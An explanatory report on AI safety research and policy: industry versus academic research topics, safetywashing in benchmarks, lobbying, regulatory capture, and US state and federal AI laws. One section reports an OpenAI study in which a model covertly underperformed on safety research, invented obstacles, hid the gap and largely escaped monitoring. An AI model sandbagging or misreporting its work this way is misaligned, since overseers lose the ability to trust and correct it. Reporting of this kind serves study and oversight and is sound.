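The forecast about model organisms now looks wrong. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published an experiment in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Companies' incentives can evidently change, perhaps because a method that once seemed academic becomes useful for testing their own products.

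Delaney and colleagues covered only pre-release work on large-scale risks. Strauss and colleagues also looked at what happens once people are using a product. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. They then searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk areas. At least one of these words appeared in about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

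Universities publish more, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The table gives papers per 1,000, with each joint paper divided among its authors' institutions.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
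| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies gave twice as much attention as universities to factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is what one would expect if commercial interests influenced the choice of topics. But the two groups gave equally little attention to persuasion, flattery and addiction, even though a company whose revenue depends on engagement has more reason to avoid those subjects. If companies had covered the eight areas at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67.

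These numbers are small and come from a keyword search. A search for "addictive", for instance, would miss a paper on "emotional dependence". The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%. They concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, while universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

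More recent figures show the same neglect of harm to users. *Brainrot* reports a search of papers from the leading technical AI conferences, where the number on AI safety grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Of roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. The search found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. False information and discrimination received the most attention.

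*Brainrot* suggests several reasons for this pattern: companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers or that put customers off, researchers prefer harms they can spot in a single piece of text, and academics tend to follow industry's lead. The paper acknowledges that this list rests heavily on its authors' perceptions. Part of the pattern can be explained without industry's influence. Testing whether students lose skills depends more on finding volunteers and following them for months than on chips, so a lack of computing power cannot be the main obstacle. Psychologists and education researchers do study these questions, but they seldom publish at technical AI conferences.

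Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives, but they add a cause that doesn't fit the four-step argument well. They think safety advocates brought concern about existential risk into the companies and then into universities, and that this concern drew attention away from products already in use and towards hypothetical future models. If they are right, some of the neglect of present harms comes from safety advocates having influence rather than lacking it.

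### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Casper and colleagues argue that research is biased even when every study is honest, because scientists study what they can measure. They can easily count a chatbot's openly racist remarks, for example, but not the subtler associations that affect how it describes different groups. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are hard to study or that only a developer could document.

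Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how it works, for instance by requiring it to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They compare process rules to nutrition labels and substantive rules to bans on ingredients.

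In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the opposing case for evidence-based AI policy, but they asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" measures. They also supported incident reporting and more research into risks. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article did not originally list. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

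The best objection to Casper and colleagues' argument is that missing evidence may mean a harm is hidden or may mean it does not exist. A regulator who treats every gap in the evidence as suspicious could justify almost any rule, and a rule written without evidence may target the wrong thing. Even reporting duties have costs, and a small developer has fewer lawyers to handle them. Casper and colleagues respond that the costs are low and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. But they do not measure those costs, which may be harder for a start-up to afford than for OpenAI.

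Limiting the duties to the most expensive models would answer much of this objection. The lack of evidence is therefore a persuasive reason to require basic reporting from large developers, who hold most of the information. It does little to justify banning a product because of an untested fear.

### When capability research passes for safety research

Safetywashing means presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model that scores higher on a test of truthfulness. The company could advertise this as a safety achievement even if the model simply knows more facts. Research statistics would then overstate how much work goes into reducing risks.

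Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ is that combination, a model's capability score is its entry in

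B · PC₁

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
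|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful or power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
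| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so four of these safety tests correlated more strongly with general ability than the ability tests typically did with each other. More capable models were also better at recognising moral norms, but this did not mean they behaved better, since they were more inclined to flatter the user.

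An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. A chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever the cause. But if ordinary progress would have brought the improvement anyway, the developer has not done anything extra for safety. A low correlation does not guarantee that a test is good, because a badly designed test could also produce one.

Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind as an example of a company misusing a test. It reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only to check ordinary question answering. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability. But safety advocates are open to the same criticism. The highest correlation in the table is for a test from scalable oversight, an area popular with safety researchers that studies how people could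 supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this was partly criticism from inside the field.

Later work supports the concern about safety tests but complicates the method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found serious technical and conceptual shortcomings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used up to 22 models to examine four safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe.

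R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated 71% with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly passed correlated only 16%. That second correlation was 85% in their first nine models, which would have suggested that the score mainly measured capability. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore not enough to accuse anyone of safetywashing.

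They also found a simpler problem with R-Judge's official score, known as F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right p of the time, which gives it a score of

2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could therefore raise a model's official score by making it label more records unsafe, without making it any better at judging danger.

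### Why do developers publish alarming findings?

Developers sometimes publish research that makes them look bad, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

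This finding is serious because developers increasingly use AI for research. If a model does over a third less on safety tasks without telling anyone, safety work could fall further behind as other research speeds up. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI acknowledged that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

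Outsiders would have struggled to discover this. OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour, and the company could track the gap as it grew during training. Industry's control of the most advanced models can therefore help reveal a risk as well as hide one, if the company looks for it and publishes what it finds.

The report is good evidence that OpenAI does not withhold every embarrassing result, but nobody outside the company knows how many others it has kept private. Publishing a result also costs a company much less than withdrawing a product. A finding about a model's hidden behaviour may make the technology seem more impressive, whereas evidence that a chatbot harms its users could help them sue the company.

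Developers sometimes publish that kind of finding too. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The trial could not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness, but it covered a subject that Strauss and colleagues and *Brainrot* found almost missing from the technical literature.

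### Could public computing close the gap?

Several governments are trying to give academics some of the computing power that companies have. In 2023, a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to provide researchers with computing power, data and training, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, but this public alternative to industry's computing relied partly on contributions from industry, including $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud computing from Microsoft.

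Even the full proposal would average $433 million a year, and the capital expenditure of the four largest technology companies in 2026 is about 1,700 times that. Other programmes are no closer to matching industry. Canada promised C$2 billion in 2024, some of it for companies, and New York State's Empire AI project for universities started with about $400 million.

Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity as equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each of Isambard's chips counts as one H100, the machine has about 0.03% of that capacity.

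Public computing programmes can be useful with far fewer chips than the companies have, because examining a published model takes far fewer chips than training it, and many researchers can share one machine. But if a programme awards computing time only on general scientific merit, much of it will go to medicine, climate science or making AI more capable. Governments that want more research on neglected risks would have to reserve some computing time for it.

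More chips would also do little to help researchers study addiction, persuasion or misinformation, because they mainly need records of how people use the products. Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered system in which approved academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. They think companies and researchers would need some legal protection to take part, because the same records could be used against a company in court.

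## How do the two sides lobby, and how could regulators be captured?

AI developers have far more lobbyists in Washington than safety advocates do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about 14 to 19 times as much on federal lobbying as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The gap in total resources is much larger. Lobbying is only one way an industry can capture its regulators, and some critics say that safety rules are themselves a form of capture.

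### What each side spends

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, which was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

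The $7.5 million figure for the third quarter may be too high. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of $4.42 million. Double counting is one possible reason for the difference. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a company's own total should already include the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports to the company's counts those fees twice. Applying POGO's growth rate to the $4.42 million gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter.

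Either sum is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent a little over $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, or about two cents for every $100 of its $16.3 billion in revenue. It could easily afford to spend ten times as much, whereas a nonprofit has to find a donor for each extra lobbyist.

*Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

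Safety groups spend less. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress. That is about $400,000 a quarter. If the group spent at that rate in the third quarter, the three companies outspent it by about 14 to 1 on the lower estimate and 19 to 1 on POGO's. Including Meta would double the lower ratio.

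AI developers also outspend groups that campaign on present harms. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republishes an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, reports that in 2025 Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights spent $1.8 million and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund spent $50,000. All three totals include lobbying unrelated to AI.

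### What the figures miss or exaggerate

US law requires lobbyists to report how much they spent and which subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. Meta's $5.9 million therefore covers its federal lobbying on all subjects that quarter.

Counts of lobbyists have a similar problem, because someone who raised AI once counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), is based on a search of House disclosure reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022.

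AI lobbying looks smaller when measured by spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, about 5% of the $2.81 billion in fees that LegiList records for all lobbying firms that year. The $130 million includes some fees for work on other subjects, because Bloomberg Government had to count the whole fee on any report that mentioned AI. But it excludes companies' own staff lobbyists, whom Public Citizen included.

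Public Citizen also counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, and corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of them. But many of these clients are not AI developers, and some oppose them. Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Amazon. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists over $1 million that year. The remaining 18% includes universities and unions as well as advocacy groups.

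Some spending never appears in these records. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that gets messaging advice from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fee. The records also leave out public relations, campaign donations and state lobbying.

The totals also don't show what a company asked for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," but Anthropic is an obvious exception. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the main subjects of its second-quarter lobbying. In Illinois, Munis reports, OpenAI backed a bill to shield developers from liability for some disasters, while Anthropic backed a rival bill that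 would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

Developers' total lobbying spending doesn't measure opposition to safety rules if it includes Anthropic's. Counting Anthropic on the safety side changes the comparison considerably. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Nvidia spent $2.45 million, while Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation together spent about $2.4 million. These figures exaggerate the safety side's strength, because they leave out Meta, which outspends all four, and because Anthropic was also lobbying for itself. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired three more lobbying firms during a bitter dispute with the Trump administration.

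### What a small safety group's lobbying consists of

The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the work in a May 2025 fundraising appeal, *Please Donate to CAIP*. Much of the job was meeting congressional staff, who advise members on subjects the members have no time to study. The group also organised briefings and, in 2024, wrote a model bill to create a federal agency that would license the most dangerous AI systems. In February 2025 it brought university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI's risks.

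All of this requires continuous funding, though not a technology company's budget. Green-Lowe wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep the group going, and that it would have to close within 30 days without new money. When a group closes, its relationships with staff are lost and the next group has to rebuild them, whereas a large company can keep the same lobbyists through years of failed bills.

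Better-funded advocates hire professional lobbyists. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in July, concerns "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and names seven lobbyists, all of whom had worked in Congress, two as members. The subjects they list are more practical than that phrase suggests, and include federal money for research on keeping AI under human control, a permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing centre, protection for whistleblowers and several bills to keep advanced chips away from China.

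Americans for Responsible Innovation has similar connections. One of its lobbyists, Douglass Calidas, was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Public Citizen notes that companies and nonprofits often hire the same lobbyists. Safety advocates can therefore buy some of the access that developers have, though they can afford less.

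### Six channels of capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in US AI policy and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

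The table gives the six channels of influence that the experts named most often. Most of the examples are more recent than the interviews.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which questions officials take up | Industry witnesses told senators that AI's advance was inevitable |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies appeal to officials directly | Six companies had 307 federal lobbyists in early 2026 |
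| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or direct research | Many leading computer scientists have had industry grants or jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what officials and the public learn | Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on AI-accelerated research |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire | President Trump hosted AI executives at a White House dinner in 2025 |
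| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage | OpenAI pays publishers for content and has funded local newsrooms at Axios |

These numbers measure what experts suspect, not how often each channel works. Some of the examples are also weak evidence of capture. A president can have dinner with executives and still regulate them, and Axios has continued to cover its funder's lobbying, as in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

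Most of the channels also leave little trace in lobbying records, so stricter disclosure rules would reveal more of the advocacy but little of the agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend a wider set of remedies, including more technical expertise in government, independent research funding and easier access to officials for civil society groups. Expertise is probably the most useful of these, because officials who can check a company's technical claims have less need to defer to the company.

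Proving capture is harder than listing its channels. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that to prove it, an analyst must define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause the shift. Tanglis and O'Grady do not meet this standard when they say that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Lobbying has grown and Congress has passed little AI regulation, but Congress has also passed little regulation on many other subjects, and the Trump administration might have favoured light rules without the lobbying.

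### Who gives regulators their evidence?

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments it receives. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned of "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by sending an agency more technical material than it or their opponents can handle.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten agencies. Removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the model against 101 hand-labelled comments. They then estimated how much each type of commenter cited in comments of the same length.

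| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation and relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write from experience and their associations make the legal case. They find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

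The study is useful evidence about who cites what, but a weak test of Wagner's theory. The theory is mainly about volume, and Tran and colleagues removed much of the difference in volume by comparing comments of equal length. They also left out supplementary attachments, such as appended reports. A company that sent an agency a long account of its own unpublished tests would appear to have supplied almost no evidence, although the agency might rely on that account more than on a dozen published papers.

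Whether commenters cite themselves may matter more than which sector they come from. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all citations to an organisation's own work. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, so this doesn't prove poor quality, but officials have less help in judging work that hasn't been peer reviewed.

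Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of options open to an official, because these organisations cite many kinds of source. Their data don't support that conclusion, because they did not record what each comment asked for, and an organisation can cite laws, news articles and research papers all in support of one demand.

The study also did not measure what agencies did with the comments, since many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text. Agencies often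 mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and rejected them. An agency that answers a company's arguments at length may be protecting its rule from a lawsuit.

### Are safety rules themselves a form of capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the safety side of regulatory capture. He wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The charge fits Stigler's theory of why industries seek regulation.

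Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense for the company, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. Amodei also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. (The exemption covers the law's main duties. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations still has some reporting to do.)

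The economic argument behind Sacks's charge is sound. Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, because a company needs roughly the same lawyers and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If compliance costs F and a company's revenue is R, the burden as a share of revenue is

F / R

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would lose 20% of it. Anthropic, with revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, would lose 0.04%. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by enough.

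Europe's data protection law suggests that a rule can help the largest firms even if they did not ask for it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google lost less than its smaller competitors, although the law was supposed to restrain companies like Google.

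Exempting small companies removes most of this effect, so the rule does little to keep anyone out of the market. If the exemption covers companies with less than $500 million in revenue, a $2 million cost would be at most 0.4% of revenue for any company the rule covers. The companies still covered are Anthropic's strongest competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, which can afford the cost as easily as Anthropic can.

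Anthropic could still gain a subtler advantage from California's law requiring developers to publish a safety policy. It had already published one, so complying cost it less than it cost a rival that had to write one from scratch. But the advantage is small, because several other leading developers had published similar policies. The second half of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic is the main cause of the state AI laws, is weaker still. Legis1 counts 38 states that passed AI laws in 2025, and one company that spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying that year is unlikely to be the main cause of all of them.

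The charge of regulatory capture fits licensing better than disclosure. A company that needs permission to train or release a model faces delay as well as paperwork, and established developers can influence the standards that newcomers must meet. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, which is consistent with a strategy of capture. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then the most prominent supporters of licensing were groups like the Center for AI Policy, which had no AI products to protect.

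Chip export controls also deserve more suspicion than they usually get in this debate. Anthropic lobbies on them and has publicly supported strict limits on sales to China. Those limits would slow its Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. Some safety advocates want the same limits for their own reasons, as the July lobbying report shows. Anthropic's commercial motive does not make the policy wrong, but it makes the company's support weaker evidence of public spirit than its support for a rule that mostly burdens Anthropic itself.

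Capture can also lead to the lighter regulation that Sacks favours. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about missing or weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups also have a financial interest in light regulation. Bloomberg Government reported that Andreessen Horowitz, for example, paid outside lobbyists $1 million for AI-related work in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. For any rule, it is useful to ask who would bear the cost, who is exempt, and whether the companies that support it would have to change anything they do.

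## Which laws has each side won or blocked?

Since 2024, AI developers and their allies have weakened or delayed most major AI safety rules that lawmakers have proposed in the United States and Europe. They have rarely stopped a rule for good, and they lost their most ambitious campaign, to have Congress override state AI laws. In the United States, a governor or the president often made the biggest concessions to industry, after legislators or officials had drafted stricter rules.

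### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut its model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

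The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI, removed criminal penalties for lying to regulators and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

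Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. This objection is fair for ordinary harms, since a small model can make dangerous mistakes in a hospital. It is less persuasive for the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, because the largest models were the most likely to pose them. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so general hostility to regulation does not explain the veto.

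Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The panel's June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers, but it includes no general duty of care or shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

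The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. Safety advocates got much less than they had asked for in 2024, but the state can now enforce safety plans that companies used to be free to ignore or abandon.

### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, also by large majorities. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It also banned them from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

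Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite the bill. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed amendments, so the final bargaining took place in private, six months after the public votes. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law, and the compromise she and the sponsors announced in December 2025 was close to her proposal.

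| Provision | Bill that passed in June | Version agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Companies covered | Developers that spend over $100 million on training | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
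| State oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

Hochul's final version dropped the release ban, the only provision that could have stopped a company from selling a product. But its 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and its new office gives the state some staff to examine what companies report. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody knows yet how firmly New York will enforce it.

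### Two failed attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the federal government to preempt state laws, and large technology companies and investors supported the freeze. Amodei called it "far too blunt". Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and many children's safety groups.

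Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, tried to save the freeze by linking it to federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where musicians wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn withdrew her support within days. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

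Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Once the measure was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, developers and their allies lost despite having a sympathetic president, a Republican majority in both chambers and far more money than their opponents.

That autumn, supporters tried again, this time to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. On December 11 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states that kept those laws.

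An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore left existing state laws in force, but it gave supporters of light regulation a threat that might discourage states from passing new ones. It also asked for a proposal to Congress that would exempt state child safety laws, which suggests the administration had learned which objections were most damaging.

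### Federal rules in 2026

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, a narrower freeze than the 2025 version, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

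House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety advocates had reason to hesitate, because the three-year freeze would have suspended California's law immediately, while the federal audits were untested. But they also passed up mandatory outside audits, which neither California nor New York had managed to enact.

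The same week, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced models. A draft from May had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The cut from 90 to 30 days was almost four-fifths of the reduction those officials wanted. Defense One's headline was *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

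Accounts differ slightly on why the text changed. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the earlier version, and quoted him saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, attributed the delay to pushback from industry, including from David Sacks. Both could be true, since lobbying works best on politicians who are already inclined to agree. The number of days matters less than it seems, because companies take part voluntarily.

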